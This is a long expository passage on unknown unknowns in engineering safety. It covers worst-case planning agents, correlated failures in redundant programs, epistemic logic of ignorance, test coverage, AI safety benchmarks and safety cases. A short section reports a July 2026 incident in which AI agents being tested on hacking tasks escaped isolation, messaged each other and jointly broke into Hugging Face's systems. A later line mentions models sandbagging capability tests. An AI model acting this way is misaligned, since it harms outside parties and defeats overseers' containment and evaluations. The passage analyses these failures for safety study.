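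### An agent that plans for the worst case

Designers can also try to build caution into the system's own decisions. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised agent, a program that chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. They prove that it can be made to avoid, with high probability, failures that its designers don't know how to describe. It works as follows:

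1. The agent starts with a set of *world-models*. Each is a complete hypothesis about which observations and rewards will follow from its actions. It gives every model a weight, and after each observation it shifts weight towards the models that predicted the observation best.
2. It takes the models in order of weight, heaviest first, until their combined weight exceeds a fraction β that the designers have chosen.
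3. For each plan, it works out the expected reward under every model in this smaller set and keeps the lowest figure. It prefers the plan whose lowest figure is highest.
4. Before acting, it considers handing the decision to a *mentor*, which may be a person or a program already known to be safe. It draws one world-model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour at random, according to its beliefs. If the mentor's way promises more than its own worst case by at least a random amount, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor chooses.

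Suppose an agent has three world-models with weights of 70, 27 and 3 per cent. A familiar action earns 0.6 under all of them. A new action earns 0.9 under the first model, 0.8 under the second and 0 under the third, in which it causes a disaster. With β at 95 per cent, the first two models are enough because their weights add up to 97 per cent. The new action's worst case is then 0.8, so the agent prefers it. With β at 98 per cent, the agent must include the third model. The new action's worst case falls to 0, so the agent prefers the familiar action.

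Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent earns at least as much as its mentor would, and that the probability of asking the mentor approaches zero. Their main safety theorem concerns any event that has never happened. If β is high enough, the agent will probably never be the first to cause it.

The proof uses a second world-model that makes the same predictions as the true one until the event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. Observations made before the event can't distinguish the two models, so the second model's weight stays a fixed proportion of the true model's. If β is high enough to keep the second model in the smaller set, any plan that would cause the event immediately has a worst-case reward of zero. The agent will choose another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, ask the mentor.

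Let w be the true model's starting weight, and let c be the twin's starting weight as a fraction of w. The probability that the agent never causes the event first is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (cw)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, a 99 per cent guarantee requires β to be 0.9999999. The designers don't have to describe the event to get this protection, but they can't calculate c for an event they haven't thought of, so they can't tell whether their β is high enough to cover it. No single value of β can cover everything, either. The weights of the possible twins add up to 1, so most twins must have very little weight, and the formula guarantees nothing useful for those.

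The theorem also requires that the agent's models include the true world, that its guesses about the mentor include the mentor's actual behaviour, and that a program can recognise the event within set limits on time and memory. The mentor can still cause a disaster, so the designers have to trust the mentor not to. The agent also avoids good events that have no precedent, such as giving a new treatment that works, unless the mentor takes the first step.

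Cohen and Hutter can satisfy the first condition by including every world that a computer program could simulate. Nobody can carry out the calculations this requires, although the two hope that practical approximations will keep much of the benefit. A practical agent would need a much smaller set of models, and its designers could leave out the true world, just as a team listing failure modes could leave one out.

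### When barriers fail together

Barriers also have failure modes that nobody has listed, and a single cause can disable several barriers at once, as the Browns Ferry fire did. Adding another barrier with the same weakness would hardly reduce that risk.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separate teams of programmers can provide independent protection. They asked students at two American universities to write 27 programs from one specification. Each program decided from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random tests to qualify. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random tests and compared their results with those of a trusted 28th program.

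The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were correct on more than 99.9 per cent of the tests. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 tests. Two or more failed together on 1,255 tests, almost ten times as many, and eight failed together on two tests.

Some programmers had independently made the same mistake. For example, the programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line. They do if the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second case. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so people working separately make mistakes in the same places.

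They concluded that redundant programs may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that such programs are useless. They cautioned that they had studied one fairly small program. Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). Two or more of their 48 versions failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the versions failed independently. Many of the shared failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

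Ron and colleagues also grouped the versions in threes and took a majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible groups never failed. But if the versions had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once in the million tests.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and reported in August that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages, and that hundreds of them had joined the attack.

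People build isolation barriers because they know agents might get out, so somebody had foreseen this failure in general terms. The broad outline of the incident doesn't show whether OpenAI's engineers had listed the particular route or the possibility that isolated agents would work together. The same ambiguity arose over Three Mile Island.

The incident is a problem for the barrier position whether or not the engineers knew of the weakness. If they knew, they should not have relied on the barrier. If they didn't, they needed a better list of the ways the barrier itself could fail.

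### Are barriers easier to understand?

Defenders of barriers can reply that a barrier is usually much simpler than the system behind it. A pump's controller may run 100,000 lines of code, while its mechanical stop may have three parts. An engineer can consider how those parts might wear, break or come loose, and can test the stop by commanding too high a flow. This is much less work than finding every reason the controller might command too high a flow. Wortman and colleagues note that regulators are reluctant to accept a protection with no backup unless engineers have tested it thoroughly and given it a substantial margin, which is more practical for a simple device.

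Engineers can also make barriers less likely to fail together by using different kinds. A mechanical stop has no software, so it can't have the programming mistake that disables a software limit. Varying only how programmers work is less promising. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in the development environment would do little to reduce the faults that make programs fail together.

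But each barrier stops only certain harms. A cap on the flow doesn't help when the tubing absorbs nitroglycerin and the patient gets too little, and a cap that protects an adult may be far too high for a baby. Somebody still has to know which harms are possible and what the safe limits are. The list of possible harms is shorter than a list of causes, but a team can't prove it is complete either.

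The reply is weaker for AI agents. A barrier around a useful agent often has to let some traffic through, so it needs software to decide what to allow. A capable agent may look for gaps in that software. Testers can instead run the agent on computers with no network connection, a barrier closer in simplicity to a mechanical stop, but then they can't observe how the agent behaves on the open internet.

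## Whether anyone can know of their own unknown unknowns

Engineers who set aside a margin for unlisted failures believe such failures exist but can't name one, because they would add any failure they could name to the list. Logicians have formalized this observation in proofs about what people can know of their own ignorance, and economists have proved a related result about possibilities a person has never thought of.

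The logicians write *Kp* for "the designer knows that p". Here p can be any statement, such as "the zero key bounces", and K always refers to the same person at the same moment. Two rules about K are fairly uncontroversial:

- The designer can know only what is true.
- If he knows "p and q", he knows p and he knows q.

### A truth that one person cannot know

The logician Frederic Fitch published a short proof in 1963 that uses only these two rules. Suppose the zero key bounces and the designer doesn't know it. Somebody else could know both facts, but the designer can't:

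1. Suppose he knows "the key bounces and I don't know that it bounces".
2. By the second rule, he knows that the key bounces.
3. By the first rule, what he knows is true, so he doesn't know that the key bounces.
4. Steps 2 and 3 contradict each other, so he can't know the statement in step 1.

A failure is an unknown unknown to someone only if it exists and they don't know about it. So no designer can know that a particular failure is one of his own unknown unknowns.

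### Ignorance of ignorance

Fitch's statement is partly about the pump, but the philosopher Kit Fine's *Ignorance of ignorance* (2017) is only about what people can know of their own ignorance. Fine calls someone *ignorant whether* p if they know neither that p is true nor that it is false. Someone is *second-order ignorant* whether p if they don't know whether they are ignorant whether p.

For example, suppose a pump chimes at start-up if its pressure sensor works. When the designer hears the chime, he knows that the sensor works. When the sensor is broken, the pump stays silent, but he draws no conclusion from the silence, so he doesn't know whether the sensor works. He also doesn't know that he is ignorant, because he can't rule out the case in which the pump chimed and he knew the sensor worked. The economist John Geanakoplos used a similar example, based on the Sherlock Holmes story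 about a dog that did nothing in the night.

Fine's proof needs a third rule, that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. Logicians call the resulting system S4. It also treats people as perfect reasoners, who know every logical truth and everything that follows from what they know. The proof goes as follows:

1. A designer who is second-order ignorant about the sensor must also be ignorant about it. If he knew whether it worked, the third rule would tell him that he knew, and he would have no doubt about whether he was ignorant.
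2. He is therefore ignorant about the sensor and doesn't know that he is. Fine calls this "Rumsfeld ignorance".
3. Rumsfeld ignorance has the form "q is true and I don't know it", where q is "I am ignorant whether the sensor works". By Fitch's proof, he can't know that he is in this condition.
4. If he knew that he was second-order ignorant, he could work out from steps 1 and 2 that he was Rumsfeld ignorant. Step 3 rules that out, so he can't know that he is second-order ignorant.

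A designer who is second-order ignorant can't know that he is, and he can't know that he isn't, because that would be false. So he doesn't know whether he is second-order ignorant, and the same argument applies at every higher level.

This leaves three possibilities for any question: the designer knows the answer, knows that he doesn't know it, or is ignorant at every level. A manufacturer with an unexplained incident report is in the second position and could start an investigation. In the third, the designer knows nothing that would suggest there is anything to investigate.

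### A complete list that nobody can recognise

Suppose an engineer could list everything she knows about a pump. If the list is complete, it seems she should be able to know that it is. She could then find out what she doesn't know by checking what isn't on the list.

Fine shows that someone can have a complete list of what she knows without being able to know that it is complete. Suppose she is second-order ignorant about a sensor, meaning that she doesn't know whether it works and doesn't know that she is ignorant of this. Her list then omits "the sensor works", "the sensor is broken" and "I am ignorant whether the sensor works". If she knew that the list was complete, she could infer from the first two omissions that she was ignorant about the sensor. But then she would know something that isn't on the list, and the list would be incomplete. She therefore can't know that it is complete.

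This is a list of what she knows, not of how the pump can fail. Fine's proof doesn't rule out knowing that a list of failure modes is complete. An engineer who knew her list was complete would have no unknown failure modes left, and the logic of K allows this. The reason to doubt such lists is that a team can't show that a list is complete by working through its own vocabulary.

### What the designer can still know

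The proofs also allow unknown unknowns to be discovered later. If a nurse reports key bounce on Tuesday, the designer can then know that the key bounces and that he didn't know it on Monday. Fitch's contradiction arises only when both halves of that statement refer to the same moment. Once he has learned about key bounce, it is no longer one of his unknown unknowns.

He can also know that there is *some* failure he doesn't know about. Fitch's proof doesn't apply here, because knowing that one exists doesn't tell him which one it is. He might know this because a patient received ten times the intended dose and nobody can explain why.

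Past surprises can support the same belief before anything goes wrong with the new pump. If each of a company's last 20 pumps had a serious failure that its engineers had not listed, a standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a probability of 21 in 22, or about 95 per cent, that the next one will too. This assumes that the new pump resembles the old ones. NASA's proposed margin for missing risks relies on similar reasoning, as does Stanford's argument that today's scientific theories have alternatives that no one has thought of.

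Fine's result does limit one kind of general knowledge. Suppose the designer has a checklist of 50 yes-or-no questions about a pump. Fine proves that in S4 the designer can't know that he is second-order ignorant about at least one of them, even if he doesn't know which.

To see why, suppose that he does know this, and that question 1 is such a question. Then, for all he knows, he knows the answer to question 1. If he did know it, he would also know that question 1 wasn't the problem and that the problem must be among the other 49. The same reasoning rules out the other questions one by one, until none is left and he still knows that one of them is the problem, which is impossible.

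This argument works only because the questions eventually run out. It doesn't apply to a designer who thinks something is missing from the checklist, because he has no fixed set of questions to eliminate.

Fine's main result also doesn't apply to probabilities. He notes that a version of it holds for belief as well as knowledge, but an engineer can prepare for something without believing it outright. If a checklist has 100 answers, each 99 per cent likely to be right, and the errors are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one answer is wrong. An engineer who is nearly sure of every answer therefore still has good reason to add a margin.

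### Knowing without knowing that one knows

Many philosophers reject the third rule, and Fine acknowledges that it is controversial. Timothy Williamson objects that knowledge requires a margin for error. Suppose a nurse judges by eye how much of a drug is left in a bag, and can be wrong by up to 10 millilitres. She knows something about the volume only if it would still be true at every volume within 10 millilitres of the real one.

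If the bag holds 60 millilitres or more, she then knows that at least 50 are left. But she knows that she knows this only if the bag holds 70 or more. At 65, the volume could be 55 for all she can tell, and at 55 she wouldn't know that at least 50 are left. So at 65 she knows that at least 50 are left, but she doesn't know that she knows.

Fine proves that without the third rule a person can know of their own second-order ignorance, and the same bag provides an example:

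| Volume in the bag | Does she know whether at least 50 ml are left? | Does she know whether she knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30 ml | Yes | Yes |
| 30 ml to just under 40 ml | Yes | No |
| 40 ml to just under 60 ml | No | No |
| 60 ml to just under 70 ml | Yes | No |
| 70 ml or more | Yes | Yes |

If the bag holds exactly 50 millilitres, every volume she can't rule out is between 40 and 60, and the last column is "No" for all of them. She therefore knows that she doesn't know whether she knows, which the proof showed to be impossible in S4.

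Fine shows that without the third rule almost any pattern of ignorance is possible, including ignorance at every even level and at no odd one. But dropping that rule doesn't help a designer identify one of his own unknown unknowns, because Fitch's proof doesn't use it. Knowing "I can't tell whether I know" is also much less useful than knowing that the key bounces.

### Possibilities that never came to mind

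The designer in Fine's proof can at least ask whether the sensor works, but someone who is unaware of a possibility cannot ask about it. Schipper (2014), in *Unawareness*, describes this as the difference between lacking information and lacking the conception. For example, the maker of drip regulators in 1850 could not ask about radio interference, having no conception of it.

Unawareness can also be ordinary. When the economist Oliver Hart was planning his house, he did not foresee that city regulations might stop him from putting the driveway where he wanted it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) use this example in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* to argue that it would be absurd to say someone in his position knows that he doesn't know about the regulations. Economists care about unawareness partly because unforeseen possibilities could stop people from writing the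 contracts that economic models predict.

Economists usually model knowledge with a set of *states*, each a full description of how the world might be. In each state, a person considers some of the states possible, and knows whatever is true in all of them. The example with the chime has two states, one in which the sensor works and one in which it doesn't. Dekel and colleagues showed that four reasonable-looking conditions leave no room for unawareness in such a model:

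- *Plausibility:* if a person is unaware of something, they don't know it, and they don't know that they don't know it.
- *KU introspection:* nobody ever knows that they are unaware of a specific thing.
- *AU introspection:* anyone who is unaware of something is also unaware of being unaware of it.
- *Necessitation:* everyone knows whatever is true in every state.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the designer is unaware of key bounce.
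2. By AU introspection, he is unaware of being unaware of it.
3. By Plausibility, he doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware of key bounce.
4. By KU introspection, there is no state in which he knows that he is unaware of key bounce. So "he doesn't know that he is unaware of key bounce" is true in every state.
5. By Necessitation, he knows the statement in step 4. This contradicts step 3, so he can't have been unaware of key bounce.

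Dekel and colleagues also tried replacing Necessitation with the rule that people know whatever follows from what they know. Under that rule, a person who is unaware of even one thing knows nothing at all, which is no more realistic.

People are plainly unaware of some things, so either the model or the conditions must be wrong. Dekel and colleagues attribute the problem to the model's states, which are used to describe the world both as the economist sees it and as the person in the model sees it. If the designer has never thought of key bounce, the possibilities he has in mind should not determine whether the key bounces.

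### Three ways out of the proof

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, separate the two jobs by arranging several sets of states in layers. States in the top layer might describe both the key and the sensor, while states in a lower layer describe only the sensor. A designer who is unaware of key bounce considers only states in the lower layer, where "the key bounces" is neither true nor false because that layer's vocabulary cannot express it.

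This blocks the proof at step 4. "He doesn't know that he is unaware of key bounce" is now true only in states that can describe key bounce. The designer isn't considering any of those states, so Necessitation doesn't imply that he knows this statement.

Heifetz and colleagues define a person as unaware of something if they don't know it and don't know that they don't know it. In *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, Holliday (2024) objects that this definition also covers people who are merely overconfident. In his example, an investor thinks he knows a firm is profitable, but the firm is hiding its losses through fraud. The investor doesn't know the firm is profitable, because it isn't, and he doesn't know that he doesn't know. By this definition, he is unaware of the firm's profitability, although he has considered it and reached a conclusion.

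The objection is a good one, and it matters in engineering. A designer who wrongly believes that the keypad filter works needs a test, while a designer who has never thought about key bounce needs someone to mention it. As Holliday points out, the two problems can be connected. The investor may be overconfident about the profits because he is unaware of that type of fraud.

Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, keep the ordinary states but question which states the conditions have to hold in. Some states in a model represent situations the economist wants to describe, while others are included only to represent what a person can't rule out. For instance, an economist modeling rational people who doubt each other's rationality has to include states in which they behave irrationally, even though the economist doesn't predict that they will.

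Fritz and Lederman argue that KU introspection should fail in some of those extra states. To represent a person who doesn't know something, a model includes a state in which that thing is false. In step 3, the designer doesn't know that he doesn't know that he is unaware, so the model needs a state in which he knows that he is unaware. No such state can exist if KU introspection holds in every state. Fritz and Lederman give a three-state model in which the person is unaware of something, Necessitation holds in every state, and the first three conditions hold in the state that represents the real situation.

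They also point out that "unaware" can mean several things. A detective who hasn't noticed the dog's silence isn't attending to it, but he understands the idea. If awareness means attention, even Plausibility is doubtful, because most people know that the universe contains more than four stars but seldom think about it.

Holliday changes Plausibility. An ordinary model treats statements that are true in exactly the same states as the same event. "The designer doesn't know that he is unaware of key bounce" is true in every state, so it counts as the same event as "it is raining or it isn't". The designer knows that it is raining or it isn't, so Plausibility implies that he can't be unaware of his own unawareness. Holliday replies that someone can know a trivial truth without having thought of every way to express it. He drops the second half of Plausibility where "the person doesn't know it"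 is true in every state, and gives examples in which the other conditions hold and people are still unaware of things.

His own model uses states that can leave questions open. In the Sherlock Holmes example, one state doesn't settle whether the dog barked, but the other two, which are more specific, do. If the dog barks, Dr Watson is aware of all three states. If it doesn't, he is aware only of the first, so the question never occurs to him.

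These disagreements are mostly about how to represent unawareness. In the situations the three models are meant to describe, there is no specific thing that a person knows they are unaware of. Dekel and colleagues accept that a person may still know they are unaware of *something*, and Fritz and Lederman give a four-state model in which this happens.

In each of the states A, B and C, the person can't conceive of the difference between the other two. In the fourth state, she can't conceive of any difference among A, B and C, and she can't rule out any of the four. In every state there is some question she can't conceive of, so she knows she is missing one. But every yes-or-no question has the same answer in at least two of A, B and C, and she can conceive of it in the remaining state. So there is no particular question that she knows she is missing.

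### What a second person can know

A nurse can know that the key bounces and that the designer doesn't know it, though the designer can't know both. Fitch's steps lead to no contradiction here, because they show only that one person knows about the bounce and another doesn't.

Fine's result doesn't rule out knowing that someone else is ignorant of his own ignorance. In the example with the chime, suppose a technician opens the pump, sees that the sensor is broken and understands that the designer has drawn no conclusion from the silence. She then knows that he is ignorant about the sensor and ignorant of his ignorance. All three rules hold for both of them, so S4 allows this.

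The second person doesn't have to know whether the failure exists. An auditor might find that no test or design document mentions the keypad, and learn from the designer's account that he has never considered whether a key might bounce. She can then know that he has overlooked the question without knowing the answer herself. If she tells him, he becomes aware of the question and can run a test. Her statement that he has never thought about key bounce is true when she begins to say it, but stops being true once he understands her.

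Two people can each know what the other is unaware of without knowing what they are unaware of themselves. In an example Schipper uses, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows that a lawsuit might reduce that value by $20, and a potential buyer knows that an innovation might raise it by $20. The owner is unaware of the innovation and the buyer is unaware of the lawsuit, but each knows that the other is unaware of the possibility they themselves have in mind.

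The owner therefore thinks a share is worth $80 or $100, and the buyer thinks it is worth $100 or $120. At a price of $100, neither sees any possible loss in trading. Heifetz and colleagues use this sort of case to show that unawareness can make speculative trade possible between rational people. If the two shared what they knew, both would see that the share could be worth more or less than $100. But each has a reason to keep quiet, as a contractor may have when a customer has overlooked a cost.

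Bringing in more people doesn't remove the limit altogether. Suppose the zero key bounces and nobody at the manufacturer, the hospital or the FDA knows it. No member of that group can know both facts, because anyone who knew that the key bounces would make the second one false. An outsider could know both, but if she joined the group, there could still be other failures that none of its members knew about.

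## What a coverage figure establishes

A manufacturer that can't name the failure modes it has missed might still claim to have found 95 per cent of the ways its system can fail. If it has found 38, it is claiming that there are 40 in all. It can't have got that total from a full list, because the list would name the other two. It needs a rule that generates every failure mode, or some other evidence that the total is 40.

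Coverage is the share of a defined set of items that testing has exercised. It is easy to calculate when a computer can count the items, as it can with lines of code, but nobody can count failure modes that way. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, call the number of unfound faults in a program "unknowable", which is why developers use measures such as code coverage as a substitute. (Statisticians also use "coverage" for the total probability of the types already seen, which they can estimate without a full list.)

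### A bug that survives full branch coverage

*Statement coverage* is the share of a program's statements that the tests run, and *branch coverage* is the share of its branches that they take. To reach 100 per cent branch coverage, the tests must make each "if" condition true at least once and false at least once.

Suppose a pump must never give a child more than 50 millilitres an hour, and a "boost" setting doubles the rate. The programmer writes:

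```
def flow_rate(rate, child, boost):
    if child:
        rate = min(rate, 50)
    if boost:
        rate = rate * 2
    return rate
```

A tester tries the first two rows of this table and stops.

| Rate entered | Child | Boost | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Yes | No | 50 | Yes |
| 80 | No | Yes | 160 | Yes |
| 80 | Yes | Yes | 100 | No, twice the child's limit |

Together, the first two tests run every line and make each "if" true once and false once, so statement and branch coverage are both 100 per cent. Yet a child on boost still gets double the permitted rate, because the program applies the limit before it doubles the rate.

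A stricter measure, *modified condition/decision coverage*, requires testers to vary each part of a compound condition such as "if A and B". The US aviation standard requires it for the most critical aircraft software, according to *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014). But each "if" in this function has only one part, so the same two tests would also score 100 per cent on this measure.

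Formal verification would expose the bug, since nobody could prove that a child never gets more than 50. But suppose 50 is too much for a premature baby, and neither the programmer nor the specification mentions premature babies. The function then has no branch for them, so a coverage tool can't report one as untested.

A test can also run a line without checking what it does. If the tester had called the function twice and ignored the answers, coverage would still have been 100 per cent.

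### Does higher coverage find more faults?

Inozemtseva and Holmes examined five large Java programs, the biggest with 724,000 lines. They planted faults by making small changes to the code, such as reversing a condition or removing a call. They drew 31,000 random sets of the developers' tests, 1,000 at each size for each program. For each set, they measured how much code it covered and how many planted faults it caught.

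Inozemtseva and Holmes found that test sets that covered more code caught more faults, but these sets also tended to contain more tests. Among sets of the same size, the correlation between coverage and faults caught was only low to moderate. Stricter kinds of coverage were no better than statement coverage at predicting how many faults a set would catch. They concluded that developers should not use coverage as a quality target.

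Their measure of success also has an uncertain denominator, because some planted faults make no difference to what a program does. For instance, if a counter goes up by one each time, no test can distinguish "stop at 10" from "stop at 10 or more". Checking thousands of changes by hand would take too long, so the researchers left out every planted fault that the developers' complete set of tests failed to catch. In Apache POI, a library for handling Microsoft documents, this removed 9,630 of 27,565 planted faults. The researchers accept that some of those removed were probably real faults that the tests were too weak to catch.

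In the same year, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues published a study of 250 Java projects that seemed to show the opposite. Statement coverage correlated strongly with catching planted faults, and the number of tests added nothing to the prediction. Gopinath and Holmes later wrote the 2020 paper on the conflict with Chen and other colleagues. They argue that experimenters should not hold the number of tests fixed, because this makes the comparison unrealistic.

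This criticism is fair. Developers usually raise coverage by adding tests for untested code, without removing other tests to keep the total fixed. A developer who goes from 40 to 80 per cent coverage can therefore expect to catch more faults, even if coverage is a poor way to rank test sets of the same size. Neither study estimates how many faults remain at 80 or even 100 per cent coverage.

### The use of a low figure

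Low coverage gives firmer information than high coverage, because a test can't reveal a fault in code that it never runs. The tests for the database HSQLDB, one of the five Java programs, ran only 27 per cent of its statements and left the other 73 per cent untested. Inozemtseva and Holmes recommend using coverage to find the parts of a program that need more testing.

Aviation engineers learn even more from the gaps in coverage. They write tests from the software's requirements and then see which code those tests don't run. Sometimes the engineers forgot a test, or the code serves no purpose. But sometimes the code does something that no requirement mentions, and the engineers then ask a question about the specification that nobody had asked before.

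### Combinations of inputs

Testing all four combinations of "child" and "boost" would have caught the bug in the pump function. Real failures can also depend on a combination of conditions. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that fails only when its altitude adjustment is set to 0 metres and its flow is below 2.2 litres a minute.

A *t-way* test set includes every combination of values for any t of the inputs. Such sets can be small because each test covers many combinations at once. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* shows 13 tests that cover every three-way combination of ten on/off settings. Testing every combination of all ten settings would take 1,024 tests.

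Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a larger case with 20 inputs of ten values each. These inputs have 10^20 possible settings, too many to test. Four inputs can be chosen in 4,845 ways, each with 10,000 combinations of values, which makes 48,450,000 four-way combinations. Each test covers 4,845 of these, so covering them all takes at least 10,000 tests, and the researchers estimate that about 20,000 would be enough in practice.

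Whether four-way testing is enough depends on how many conditions real failures need. Kuhn and colleagues analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies:

- Among 109 recalls of medical devices, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97 per cent of the flaws. The most complicated failure needed four conditions.
- In the Mozilla browser and the Apache server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70 per cent of the failures, and none needed more than six.
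- For the planning software on a NASA spacecraft, testing pairs found over 80 per cent of some kinds of bug, but only about half of the bugs in its engine and interface.

In all the software reviewed, no failure needed more than six conditions to trigger it. Kuhn's *Our Research Program* now reports the same limit for thousands of failures. If the limit held for every fault in a system, six-way testing would be as good as testing everything, at least where each input has few possible values and the order of events doesn't matter. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from NIST, the US standards agency where Kuhn did this work, calls such testing "effectively exhaustive" but adds that it cannot guarantee finding every defect.

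This is the best evidence for any of these coverage measures, because it comes from failures in real software. But the researchers could count only failures that somebody had noticed and explained. A failure that needs eight conditions at once will usually be rare and hard to reproduce, so it is less likely to be fully recorded in a database. In the medical study, 233 of the 342 recalls contained too little information to use.

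Testers must also divide continuous inputs into groups and assume that the system behaves the same way for every value in a group. Suppose a tester of the altitude device puts every flow from 0 to 5 litres a minute into one group and picks 3 to represent it. The test set can cover every pair of groups and still miss the failure below 2.2 litres a minute. A tester can also leave out an input. The movement of the contacts that causes key bounce, for example, wouldn't appear on a list of the pump's settings.

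### Neurons and driving scenarios

Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the network runs almost the same code on every input. In *DeepXplore* (2017), Kexin Pei and colleagues instead proposed *neuron coverage*, the share of a network's neurons that at least one test activates.

A single test can achieve full neuron coverage and still miss a failure, as a slightly changed version of the first toy network from the discussion of interval bounds shows. For x from 0.4 to 0.6, its only neuron still computes h = ReLU(2x − 1), but the output is now y = 1 − 6h. The specification still requires y to stay above 0. A test at x = 0.55 gives h = 0.1 and y = 0.4, so it passes, and because it activates the only neuron, neuron coverage is 100 per cent. But at x = 0.6, h is 0.2 and y is −0.2, which violates the specification.

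Activating every neuron takes more effort in a larger network. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether that effort is worthwhile. They found that tests generated to raise neuron coverage detected fewer defects, looked less natural and pushed the networks towards a narrower range of answers. Zenan Li and colleagues had argued a year earlier that tests built for high coverage find faults mainly because their makers search for inputs that fool the network. On this evidence, neuron coverage is a much weaker guide than code coverage, where the main dispute is over how strongly it predicts success at finding faults.

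Makers of self-driving cars count scenarios. The ISO 21448 standard, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken, such as a camera failing to recognise a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers are supposed to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios by improving the design, and to search for unknown ones until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

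The standard doesn't require anyone to list every scenario, which is sensible because the size of the unknown areas can't be measured. But a coverage percentage can only be calculated against a catalogue of scenarios. Suppose a developer lists five types of road, four kinds of weather, three levels of light and ten manoeuvres, and tests all 600 combinations on dry roads. A colleague then points out that roads can also be wet or icy. The catalogue grows to 1,800 combinations and coverage falls from 100 per cent to 33, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

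### Benchmarks for unknown unknowns

AI developers often test models with *benchmarks*, standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and sorts them using Rumsfeld's terms.

| Category | What the benchmark looks for | Example | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Documented risks, usually with prepared prompts | Offensive language | 170 |
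| Known unknowns | New forms of a risk that people expect | Automated search for new ways past a model's safeguards | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Problems known elsewhere that safety tests overlook | Errors on data unlike the training data | 5 |
| Unknown unknowns | Behaviour that nobody anticipated | Open-ended tests of several AI agents together | 2 |

The researchers divided the benchmarks among themselves and checked one another's decisions. They describe the counts as indicative, and some benchmarks could reasonably go in another row. But 81 per cent are in the first row, so moving a few would still leave most of them there. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, also lists unknown unknowns among the systemic flaws.

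Nobody can write a test for one of their own unknown unknowns, so the two benchmarks in the last row leave room for results nobody expected. For one of them, Ethan Perez and colleagues had language models write the test questions. The results drew attention to behaviour such as *sycophancy*, in which a model tells users what they seem to want to hear.

Anyone who runs the same questions on a new model today is checking for a known failure, so "unknown unknown" fits only the original search. An open-ended search also produces a count of surprises but no total to divide it by. If the search finds nothing, the model may be safe or the search may have been weak.

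Yu and colleagues accept that nobody can enumerate the unknowns, but they still want more open-ended searches. They also recommend that every benchmark state which risks it leaves out, much as code coverage is most useful for showing which code hasn't been tested. Of the 210 benchmarks, 143 test only single exchanges with a model, so they can't reveal a failure that develops over a long conversation.

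Their review also used a stopping rule. After 160 benchmarks, further batches showed no new design patterns, so the researchers read 50 more to confirm this and then stopped. If those 50 were independent draws and none showed a new pattern, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 6 per cent on the chance that the next benchmark would show one.

Even a complete set of tasks can give a misleading total, because a simple percentage weights every task equally. Claude 3 Haiku refused similar shares of a benchmark's requests for sexual content (about 81 per cent) and requests involving violence or extremism (about 85 per cent), but requests for sexual content were over seven times as common in a collection of real conversations. From these figures, Yu and colleagues estimate that unrefused requests for sexual content would make up about 1.2 per cent of all queries, and unrefused requests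 involving violence or extremism about 0.12 per cent.

### Completeness claims in safety cases

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks a main claim into smaller claims, and the argument holds only if they leave nothing out.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examines a template whose main claim is that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Two smaller claims support it: that the system would give no real help to people using conventional cyberattacks, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. "Novel" covers every attack that isn't conventional, so the developer has to show that the system poses no risk of attacks that nobody can yet describe.

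Reviewers challenge a safety case by looking for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, its evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, a reviewer might suspect that a model did badly on a test of dangerous skills because it was *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. The developer can then show that the doubt is unfounded, change the system or the argument, or explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. Assurance 2.0, the method that Barrett and colleagues use, aims for a case in which no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. This is also a claim of completeness, because it covers doubts that nobody has raised.

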